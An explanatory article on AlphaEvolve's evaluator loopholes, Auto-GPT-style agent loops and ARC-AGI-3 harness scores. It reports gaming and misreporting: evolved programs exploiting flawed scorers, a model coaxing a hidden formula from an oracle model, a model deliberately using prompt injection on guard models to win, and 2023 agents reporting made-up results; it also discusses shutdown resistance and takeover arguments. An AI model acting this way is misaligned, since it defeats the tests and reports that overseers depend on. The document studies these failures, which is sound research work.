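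AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch (2023), found new solutions to the cap set problem in combinatorics and better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines, used millions of samples from small language models, and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines, needs only thousands of samples, and works better with stronger models.

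### Results in mathematics and at Google

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several cases.

| Problem | Best before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
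| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (more is better) | 110 | 112 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| k²/n for k integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n (less is better) | 2.657 | 2.639 |
| Volume of a solid "sofa" that can pass two corners in a corridor (more is better) | 1.770 | at least 1.81 |

Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, and beating the published record on one of the easier problems cost only a few dollars in model calls. Some results needed expert help. The search beat the record for differences only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction, and it found the 112 grid points after they suggested a nearly symmetrical arrangement. Mathematicians have since beaten some of the other records with more traditional methods.

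AlphaEvolve also clearly failed at some tasks. One was to write a long sequence of plus and minus signs that stays balanced in a certain sense. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 signs, but AlphaEvolve reached about 200 without a hint and 380 with one. It also found no counterexample to several famous conjectures. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

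Google also uses the system on its own infrastructure. Google DeepMind reported in a 2025 white paper that AlphaEvolve had found a scheduling rule for data centres that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up a routine used in training the Gemini models by 23 percent, which shortened training by 1 percent. A simulator based on past workloads scored the scheduling rules, so the search did not act on live data centres, unlike an agent loop that works on a running system.

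### Loopholes in the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. It happened on the very first problem they tried, which concerns how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For a non-negative function f, the quantity to maximize is

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ f(x) dx)²

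Mathematicians had already proved that this can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator approximated the integrals numerically, and the model could propose any function. Each time, the search eventually found a highly irregular function with an impossibly high score.

Suppose, for example, that the software estimates ∫ f from 100 evenly spaced points, and that f equals 1 except very close to those points, where it drops to 0.01. The true integral is almost 1, but the estimate is 0.01. If the software samples the numerator at other points, dividing it by the square of the estimate makes the score about 10,000 times too high.

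The researchers didn't repeat this experiment, but they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, so that passing the finite check would guarantee the global condition. For such functions, the overlap changes linearly with the shift t, except at shifts where the steps line up, where its slope can change. If a whole number of steps fits into the interval from 0 to 1, checking those shifts finds the exact minimum.

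They did repair the evaluator for a problem about triangles in large networks. The problem is to find the smallest share of all possible triangles that a network can have if it has a share ρ of all possible links. The answer is a known curve, made of arcs that bulge upwards between corner points. Each evolved program produced 100 networks. The evaluator plotted them as points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which the search had to minimize. The search soon reached a smaller area than the one under the true curve.

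The straight lines caused the problem. A network with half of all possible links can have no triangles, and one with two thirds of them must have at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. Halfway between, at a link share of ρ = 7/12, a straight line gives a triangle share of 0.111, but the true minimum is 0.119. The evaluator was therefore giving credit for networks that can't exist, and the evolved programs placed their points so that the lines cut off as much as possible of the bulges in the true curve.

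To fix this, the new evaluator used the fact that the minimum share of triangles never falls as ρ grows and rises at most three times as fast as ρ. It drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line with slope 3 to the right, then took the lowest line at each ρ. With the two points above, this gives 0.222 at ρ = 7/12, which is too high. But the search can't gain from a false claim, because the estimate is never below the true minimum. Adding points lowers the estimate, and with this evaluator the search converged to the correct curve.

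In another experiment, the weak part of the evaluator was a language model. The evolved programs had to identify hidden mathematical functions. A program earned 1,000 units for a correct guess, but lost 1 for each value of the function it looked up and 10 for each question it asked an "oracle". The oracle was a language model that knew the function and had instructions never to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model.

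At first the programs' questions were sensible, such as whether the function was periodic. Later programs used wording that sometimes led the oracle to repeat the formula in its answer, and the best programs then differed mainly in how quickly they got it to do so. The researchers restricted the oracle to "yes" and "no" and counted any other answer as "yes". This stopped it from revealing the formula, but the oracle, a cheap model, was often wrong, and the final programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

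In the overlap and triangle problems, the failure was easy to recognise because a theorem set a limit on the score. No known theorem limits how good a data-centre schedule can be, so a slightly inflated score there would look like progress.

A surprising score can also be correct. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the search kept falling short of a result the researchers believed was possible. They looked at its best examples and realised they had overlooked a condition in the problem. They then proposed two corrected inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

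Georgiev and colleagues designed some evaluators to prevent exploits from the start. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders that all touch each other. The search could exploit rounding errors by proposing nearly parallel cylinders that meet very far away, so the researchers required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100. Stricter checks can be slow. For another problem, they had a fast evaluator that rounded numbers and could be exploited, and a slower one that used exact fractions.

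### Perfect scores that were artefacts

Loopholes are harder to notice when nobody knows the right answer. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes such a case from geometry. Mathematicians smooth out the sharp points of a shape by repeatedly modifying it. To prove that this process ends, they look for a *ranking function*, a value that keeps falling and can't fall forever. For shapes defined over some number systems, nobody has found one that works in general. Bérczi built a simplified simulation of the process and had AlphaEvolve look for a function that reached a new lowest value at least once every five steps.

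Some early candidates used signals that depended on time, such as the number of surfaces the process had created so far. This count rises at every step, so a function that falls as the count rises passes the test for any shape without explaining anything about the geometry. Bérczi therefore added a check that identical inputs give identical outputs.

That check catches hidden memory and randomness, but not a clock in the input. All three of Bérczi's final ranking functions contain a term that lowers the rank as a record of past steps grows. In his simulation, this record grows at every step while the process works on the same coordinate. Bérczi considers the record a legitimate input because established methods also use information about surfaces created earlier. He may well be right, but the evaluator can't determine whether the input is legitimate.

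Perfect scores were also unreliable, because some came from a weak test set or a defect in the scoring. Bérczi logged detailed results for each run, which helped him spot these cases. One of the better functions passed all 71 test shapes, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then found another shape on which the function failed. Bérczi added that shape and others to bring the set to 100, and after about four more hours AlphaEvolve had a function that passed them all. He presents the general claims suggested by his experiments as conjectures.

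The project took about eleven runs, each lasting between three hours and two days. Most of the work went into the test shapes, inputs, penalties and stopping rules. The first evaluator required a fall at every step, which was so strict that the search made almost no progress. An early test set was too varied, and a representative best candidate solved only 14 cases and broke the rules 1,668 times.

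In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) reports about ten runs on each of three further problems. He preferred several short runs to one long one because he could close loopholes between runs. To keep programs from relying on arbitrary labels, he typically scored each program on several randomly relabelled copies of a test case and counted the worst result, or something close to it.

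He also gave partial credit for progress, because if every failure gets the same score, the search can't favor programs that are closer to a solution. According to Bérczi, program search without such a smooth score tends to stagnate or exploit the evaluator. But partial credit is also a proxy, and each term added to the score is another way for a program to score well without solving the problem.

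These accounts come from one mathematician, and they describe much more work than the few hours of preparation that Georgiev and colleagues report. The difference is probably due to the problems, since code can easily count spheres, while Bérczi first had to work out how to measure what he was looking for.

### Selection, or a model that reads the task?

These cases suggest that a system can find loopholes even if the model inside it doesn't look for them. As with natural selection, the process needs no foresight. The model only has to produce varied programs, and selection keeps any change that raises the score, whether it solves the problem or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

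The triangle problem is some of the best evidence for this reading. The prompt asked only for 100 lists of numbers and didn't name the problem, but the search found the flaw anyway. It is unclear from the description whether the model could see the scoring code. A tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad also shows how strongly the evaluator shapes the result. The prompt asked for a method that works for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only perfect-square sizes. The search found optimal tilings for those sizes, and its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

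Other experiments show that the model contributes much more than random variation. In one, the researchers gave it the scoring code for a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, without saying what the code was for. The model worked out the best solution from the code in one or two rounds, including a small margin for the code's rounding tolerance. In another, they ran the same search twice, and the second time they told the model how good a solution was possible. The second run almost immediately found much better solutions, and selection can't explain the difference because both runs used the same evaluator.

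The clearest evidence that the variation isn't blind comes from a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. The evolved program could ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door, and the top prize was $110. Cheap language models played the guards, some of whom had to lie. The search soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its complicated questions. The model proposing the programs identified this problem in its notes and tried simpler wording, which raised the average to $94.

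The model then proposed tricking the guards with prompt injection (text in a question that overrides a model's instructions). In its notes, it described this as attacking the simulation instead of following the puzzle's rules. After several more attempts, a question that falsely announced a change to the guards' instructions earned the full $110. The model had described the exploit before trying it, so selection did not merely preserve a chance discovery. Selection still contributed, because the evaluator scored the correct strategy poorly and rewarded the trick.

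The Gemini models in AlphaEvolve were also trained with reinforcement learning and may have learned to exploit scores before the search began. The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim. Selection can find loopholes without a model that seeks them, but in at least one of these cases the model was deliberately looking for a way around the rules.

An experiment could separate the effect of the model reading the scoring code from the effect of selection by using an evaluator with a known flaw. Researchers could show the model the scoring code in some runs and only the scores in others. They could also replace the model with random edits, or turn off selection by generating the same number of programs without feeding any back. If the model finds the flaw by reading the code, the exploit should appear among the first programs when the code is visible, even without selection.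 If the exploit comes mainly from selection, it should also appear when the code is hidden, but later and only in runs that feed high-scoring programs back.

Researchers could also use existing records to trace an exploit back through its ancestors and see whether it developed through many small gains in score or appeared in a single edit, with a note from the model describing the flaw. Bérczi's runs on the combinatorics problems typically left records of more than 5,000 candidates.

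## Auto-GPT and the agent loop

An agent loop, such as the script that pursued the kettle refund, usually follows a single line of work, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a pool of competing programs and builds on the best ones. Auto-GPT, an open-source program, made agent loops famous in the spring of 2023, when it became the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Auto-GPT did badly on long tasks, but today's coding tools use much the same loop.

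### The loop step by step

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe the structure of four agents they built at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The pseudocode below follows that structure and adds an automatic test, which is common in coding.

```
goal   = "Fix the function so that it returns the right date"
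memory = empty

repeat until the budget runs out:
    prompt      = instructions + allowed actions + goal + memory
    proposal    = model(prompt)
    action      = the command found in the proposal
    if action is "finish": stop
    observation = execute(action)
    result      = run_tests()
    memory      = memory + proposal + observation + result
    if all tests pass: stop
```

The model keeps no record between calls, so the scaffold sends the goal and the history again every time. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, and on long tasks the history exceeds that limit. When this happened, METR's simplest scaffold dropped the oldest actions. Newer scaffolds often compress the history instead. *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark of robot control in simulation, ran Claude and GPT models in scaffolds that do this.

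This loop stops when the tests pass, when the model writes "finish", or when the budget runs out. The tests are the scorer if passing them ends the run, but a model that ends the run by writing "finish" is judging its own work. A run in *RoboARCade* stops only when the agent declares the task done or uses up its budget, and a program then checks what the robot achieved.

Suppose a shop's program has a function that gives the last day for returning a product, 14 days after purchase. Three tests check the day and month for purchases on 3 March, 25 March and 20 December. A run of the loop might go like this:

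| Step | Proposed action | Observation | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the file | The code adds 14 to the day of the month | 1 of 3 pass; 25 March gives "39 March" |
| 2 | If the day is above 31, subtract 31 and go to the next month | File saved | 2 of 3 pass; 20 December gives "day 3 of month 13" |
| 3 | Use the standard date library to add 14 days | File saved | 3 of 3 pass; the loop stops |

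The first edit was wrong, but the agent saved the failed test to its memory and corrected the mistake in the second edit, which would not have been possible with a single sample from the model.

At step 3, the model could instead have kept its own calculation and added a line that turns month 13 into January. All three tests would have passed. But April has only 30 days, so a purchase on 25 April would get a deadline of 8 May instead of 9 May. A model could exploit this loophole in the tests by accident while trying to fix the function.

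### From ReAct to coding tools

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described an influential early version of the loop. It used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The prompt contained one to six worked examples of a person solving a similar task.

At step t, an agent chooses an action from a set A on the basis of its context, which is everything it has observed and done so far:

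c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

ReAct expands the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L, called a *thought*, has no effect outside the system and returns no observation, but it is added to the context and so influences later actions. For factual questions, the actions in A were searching Wikipedia, looking up a phrase on a page, and finishing with an answer.

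In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct succeeded in 71 percent of 134 games with the best of six prompts and 57 percent on average. A version without thoughts succeeded in 45 percent, and a system trained to imitate experts succeeded in 37 percent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought the right product 40 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for human experts.

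ReAct's performance may come from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than from the thoughts the model writes. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reached this conclusion after varying the prompts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could spoil the results.

Toran Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023. Three days later, Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, which keeps a list of tasks in its memory. An Auto-GPT user typed in a role and up to five goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue them with a web browser and files. At every step, the model wrote down its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism before it chose a tool. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) describes agents of this kind as systems that receive only high-level goals,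 without step-by-step guidance.

Coding has since become a major use of the loop. According to *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, widely used harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex CLI give the model tools and run a control loop for planning, using the tools, recovering from errors and finishing the task. The benchmark uses its own plain scaffold because a score from a commercial harness reflects the harness's engineering as well as the model.

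### Why the loops of 2023 failed at long tasks

METR gave its four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, 12 tasks each. They completed the task in 9 of the 48 runs, all on the four easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or looking up a number on Wikipedia. None managed to set up a Bitcoin wallet or count the dogs in a picture.

The agents often had sensible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they could not deal with setbacks. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't finish. Others invented results, or blamed their login details when the problem was a mistake in the code. In one task, an agent had to make its own scaffold restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it ran a command that would have shut the agent down if the scaffold had been running on that machine.

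The repetition may come from always taking the model's most likely output, as METR did. Yao and colleagues did the same, saw the same problem and suspected this method. If a failed step barely changes the prompt, the most likely next action may be the same one again. Giving the agent more steps was then of little use. On one set of Wikipedia questions, Yao and colleagues stopped runs after seven steps, because more steps did not help and fewer than 1 percent of the correct answers had needed all seven.

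Auto-GPT itself did poorly on GAIA, a set of 466 questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a figure on a website and converting it. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, report that people answered 92 percent correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand 15 percent. They called Auto-GPT's results disappointing, although one of them worked at the AutoGPT project, and suspected that the way it called GPT-4 was partly to blame. A table in *Eliza* (2025) gives the scores in percent by difficulty:

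| System | Level 1 (up to about 5 steps) | Level 2 (about 5 to 10 steps) | Level 3 (any number of steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.68 | 1.89 | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 15.05 | 0.63 | 0 |

By these figures, the loop helped on the shortest questions but not on the longer ones. Agents showed similar limits on other benchmarks of the time. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the best GPT-4 agent solved 10.59 percent of the tasks in WebArena, a set of working copies of common kinds of website. *AgentBench* (2023) tested 27 models and identified poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following as the main obstacles.

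*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points to small errors that compound over long sequences. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes 20 steps 36 percent of the time and 50 steps 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 50 steps 61 percent of the time. A modest gain in reliability, or some ability to notice and repair mistakes, can therefore make a useless loop useful.

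### Better models in the same loop

Yang and colleagues kept the Auto-GPT loop and changed the model. In ALFWorld, GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5 percent of games and GPT-3.5 in 7.5 percent. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero because it could not write its commands in the required format. None of the models did well when given only a description of the tools, so the researchers added one to three examples.

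Formatting is now a minor problem. In *Claw-Eval*, the software rejected the format of only 3.3 percent of the tool calls made by 14 recent models. GAIA scores have also risen. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that, on 165 of the questions and in the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 49.7 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 50.3 percent in a different scaffold, so the choice between these two scaffolds hardly mattered for that model. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the questions and scaffolds differ, and the answers to these 165 questions are public. Even so, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* probably goes too far in calling the early agents' problems an architectural limit that scaling can't solve.

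Training on tool use is a likely reason for the improvement, though these scores can't separate its effect from that of larger models and better data. The best direct evidence is an early experiment in which Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct runs that ended in a correct answer and trained smaller PaLM models to imitate them. ReAct went from the worst of four methods for the small models to the best after this training. The trained model with 8 billion parameters also beat every prompting method on the one with 62 billion.

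That training set contained only runs that reached the right answer, so the trained weights already reflect some selection by outcome, as weights do after reinforcement learning on tasks.

METR offers weaker evidence. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than an early version. But the early version could also process less text at once, which may explain the difference.

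Models in early 2026 still struggled with long tasks. In *YC-Bench*, He, Jain and colleagues (2026) had 12 models run a startup for one simulated year, over hundreds of turns. Only three consistently ended with more than their starting capital of $200,000. *AgentLongBench* (2026) reports that accuracy drops sharply as episodes grow longer, especially when a model must track a changing state.

### Thirty attempts at one test

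A loop that no longer gives up early also has more chances to find a loophole. Count each edit followed by a test run as one attempt. Suppose that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of an honest pass and a 2 percent chance of a loophole pass, and that the loop stops at the first pass or after 30 attempts. An attempt can end the run only if all earlier ones failed, and each fails with a probability of 0.93, so

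P(loophole) = 0.02 × (1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + … + 0.93²⁹) = (0.02 / 0.07) × (1 − 0.93³⁰) ≈ 0.25

If the task is impossible, for example because two requirements contradict each other, no honest pass can end the run, and the chance of a loophole pass is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. The table gives the results for other limits in percent.

| Attempts allowed | Honest pass | Loophole pass | No pass | Loophole pass if the task is impossible |
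|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 93.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 36.9 | 14.7 | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 63.3 | 25.3 | 11.3 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 71.4 | 28.6 | 0.1 | 86.7 |

When an honest pass is possible, loopholes make up two sevenths of all passes, and lowering the limit on attempts doesn't change that share because it reduces both kinds of pass in the same proportion. A better test would reduce the share. If it caught half of the loopholes, only 14 percent of runs with 30 attempts would end in one.

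Users often don't know whether a task is possible, so they have more reason to check a pass that comes after many attempts. If half of all tasks are impossible, a pass on the first attempt comes from a loophole 44 percent of the time, and a pass on the thirtieth attempt does 69 percent of the time. The share rises because most of the possible tasks have already ended by then.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, that their chances of success stay the same, and that the test is fixed. The loop is then a form of best-of-n, because a program that made all 30 attempts and returned a passing one at random would end with a loophole equally often. The n-fold bound also holds, though at 60 percent it is loose.

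Real loops break all three assumptions. Attempts are not independent, because each prompt contains the earlier failures. An agent that repeats the same failed edit 30 times has in effect made one attempt, so its total chance of passing through a loophole stays near 2 percent. Useful error messages can raise the chance of an honest pass, as in the date example, but they also reveal what the test checks. If the chance of a loophole pass rose to 6 percent per attempt after ten failures and the chance of an honest pass stayed at 5 percent, the total chance of a loophole pass would be 39 percent instead of 25. The test is fixed only if the agent has no permission to edit it.

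### Goals in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents of this kind are safer than the alternatives. The *language agents* they describe store goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file, and a language model chooses the next action. Anyone can open the file and read the agent's goals.

They also expect such agents to understand their goals better than systems that learn from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot learned to flip the red block over instead. Researchers could simply tell a language agent to put the red block on the blue one, and its model would not treat flipping the block as success.

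To show how much this could matter, they start from an estimate by Carlsmith (2021). He put the chance that humanity loses control of human-level AI, with catastrophic results, at about 10 percent if such AI is built:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The factors are the chances that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some systems then seek power, that this permanently disempowers humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third factors by ten and halve the second, which gives 0.05 percent. With milder reductions they get 1.9 percent. They chose the reductions by judgement, so these figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it.

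The loop above supports part of their case. The goal and the memory are plain text, and a person can read each command before the software executes it. METR's staff checked many actions with side effects this way, and redirected the agents' phishing emails to staff addresses. This control depends on people having time to read, and a single METR run could include more than a hundred actions.

The argument about rewards is weaker. In the date example, the written goal is to return the right date, but the loop stops when three tests pass. The flawed fix for April passes them, so the loop stops even though the goal hasn't been met. So writing the goal in English doesn't remove the problem of a badly specified reward if an automatic test still determines when the work is done. Without a test, the run ends when the model judges that the work is done, and the agents of 2023 often reported made-up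 results.

Plain language can also mislead. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a 2023 online reply, points out that instructions are ambiguous and that models sometimes attach unexpected meanings to words. It repeats Dan Neidle's claim that Auto-GPT, asked only to find people who advertise tax avoidance schemes, also tried to report them to the UK tax authority. This is a single second-hand anecdote, but the behaviour is easy to imagine.

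An inspector should trust the log of executed commands more than the readable thoughts in which the agent states its reasons for them. Yao and colleagues could correct an agent's behaviour by editing its thoughts, so the thoughts had some influence. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* found that performance did not depend on the kind of guidance the thoughts contained.

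### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that an advanced model might have goals of its own and write plans that secretly serve them. They reply that the model has no information that its outputs drive an agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it could carry out a long plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

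The first part of this reply was already false for METR's agents in 2023. METR told the model in its prompt that a scaffold would execute its commands and that the loop let it "interact with the world, and see the effects of its actions". The prompt also gave the location of the scaffold's code. An agent prompt has to explain at least the available commands, and models trained on tool use have plenty of experience with such loops.

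The weights stay fixed during a run, but developers train later models on the results of earlier runs. A model also wouldn't always need to store a plan. If it has a stable tendency to favour some outcome, it can work out a suitable next step from scratch at every call, with nothing suspicious in the memory.

*Scaffolded LLMs* adds that a system made of separate, readable parts is easy to modify, including for the system itself. In the pseudocode, the goal is a line that the model can't change, but it could if the allowed actions included editing the scaffold's files.

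Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mainly compare language agents with agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they recommend investing in language agents. Developers now train leading models with reinforcement learning and then run them in loops with goals written in English, so the resulting agents have both the advantages of readable goals and the problems of learned rewards.

### Harmless parts and persistent wholes

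Others argue that even if the model is harmless, the agent built on it may not be. A calculator without aims can still be part of a machine that pursues a goal. On this view, most of the goal-directed behaviour comes from the scaffold, which prompts the model to plan, act, criticise and try again.

The retry calculation supports the first half of this view. A safety test of the model alone, using single attempts, would measure a loophole rate of 2 percent, but the loop around the same model delivers a loophole 25 percent of the time.

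Auto-GPT's history is some evidence against the idea that the scaffold supplies most of an agent's goal-directedness. Auto-GPT had a goal, a memory and instructions to continue, but it still failed to make progress on long tasks. The scaffold supplied the target, but the ability to get past obstacles had to come from the model.

Some researchers who worry about losing control of AI go further and argue that success at long tasks and want-like behaviour are nearly the same thing, because surprises keep arising and a system can reach a distant target only if it resumes pursuing it after each one. They say a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it.

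The failures of 2023 fit this argument. The agents kept clicking the same wrong button, drifted to another subject or gave up. They were bad both at long tasks and at keeping to a target. An agent that finishes a task of hundreds of steps must have returned to its target many times.

However, the argument applies to the whole system, which keeps working towards the same goal because the scaffold repeats that goal in every prompt. If the prompt contains a different goal, the same model works towards that one instead. Critics therefore predict that models will handle long tasks without acquiring any general aim that carries over between situations.

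The same researchers also claim that a system may pursue a target other than the one its developers trained it on or asked for, and that a capable system would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The date example shows a mild form of the first problem, because code can pass the three tests and still return the wrong date. The second claim does not follow from the loop alone. Ordinary code outside the model enforces the budget that ends a run, and the model can resist it only if it can reach that code and has learned to overcome such obstacles.

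An experimenter could test whether the direction comes from the scaffold or the model by changing the goal halfway through a long run and rewriting the memory to match. If the scaffold supplies the direction, the model should switch to the new goal. If the model resumes the old goal because of files and programs left over from the first half, or tries to undo the change, then some of the direction comes from the model.

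## One model under two harnesses: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on the same set of puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another. The gap gives some idea of how much of an agent's competence depends on the software around the model.

### Games without instructions

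ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and what ends a level by trial and error. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. It published 25 games and kept the rest private. Astra's two scores come from 55 private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

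A model does get one instruction from the harness. The system prompt in the paper begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model must discover what winning consists of.

For every level that a model completes, its score is

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a fairly efficient human player needed. A level that the model doesn't finish scores zero, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as the human player gets 0.25 for each, and its score for the game is 0.25 × 6/15, or 10 percent.

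A score of 62.7 percent could therefore mean that Astra finished every level but took about 26 percent more actions than people did, or that it played efficiently but failed many of the later levels. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

### What each harness remembers

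The *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface, without tools. It passes the model's visible reply to the next turn, so the model has to include in that reply anything it will need later. Models like Astra also produce private reasoning before each reply.

OpenAI objected to this arrangement in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again at every turn.

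The company then ran Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost.

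ARC Prize's *Provider Adapter harness* gives Astra these two features, which mainly improve the model's memory. Neither feature generates several replies and picks the best, as best-of-n does, or suggests a strategy for the games.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it replies. The table gives the scores in percent, the gap between them in points, and the cost of each whole run in thousands of dollars.

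| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |

The two published figures are the best result from each harness, at different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses is smallest at max effort and largest at low effort. Picking the best of six runs is a small case of best-of-n, but it hardly inflates the 99.9 percent score, since the other five Provider Adapter runs all scored at least 96.7 percent.

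Changing the reasoning effort changed Astra's score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the other. Much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness probably went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out. Astra scored twice as high in that harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result, but without private reasoning, Astra may have done more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

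The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every level of effort. In best-of-n and tree search, a better score usually takes more computation. Here the better harness used less because the model didn't have to repeat its work.

### The dispute over the two scores

ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats them as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and noted that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

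Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison to 62.7 against 7.8 and admitted that the site had made the same mistake. The article also reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five other figures in its launch post after publishing it. Two Stanford researchers use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves, while Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes routine. This criticism applies less to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published the result for every setting.

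TNW's headline goes too far, though, because the model accounts for more of the rise than the harness does, whichever is changed first. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, and changing the harness then added 37. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so Astra's lead over Sol with these features is probably at least 60 points. The rise can't be divided exactly between model and harness because their effects depend on each other, since better memory helps little if the model hasn't understood anything worth remembering.

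### Other models in weaker and stronger harnesses

The gain from a harness varies widely from game to game. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers had built by hand. On another game, it scored 0.0 percent with and without the harness. The researchers had designed their harnesses around three other games, so both results show how well the software carried over to new ones.

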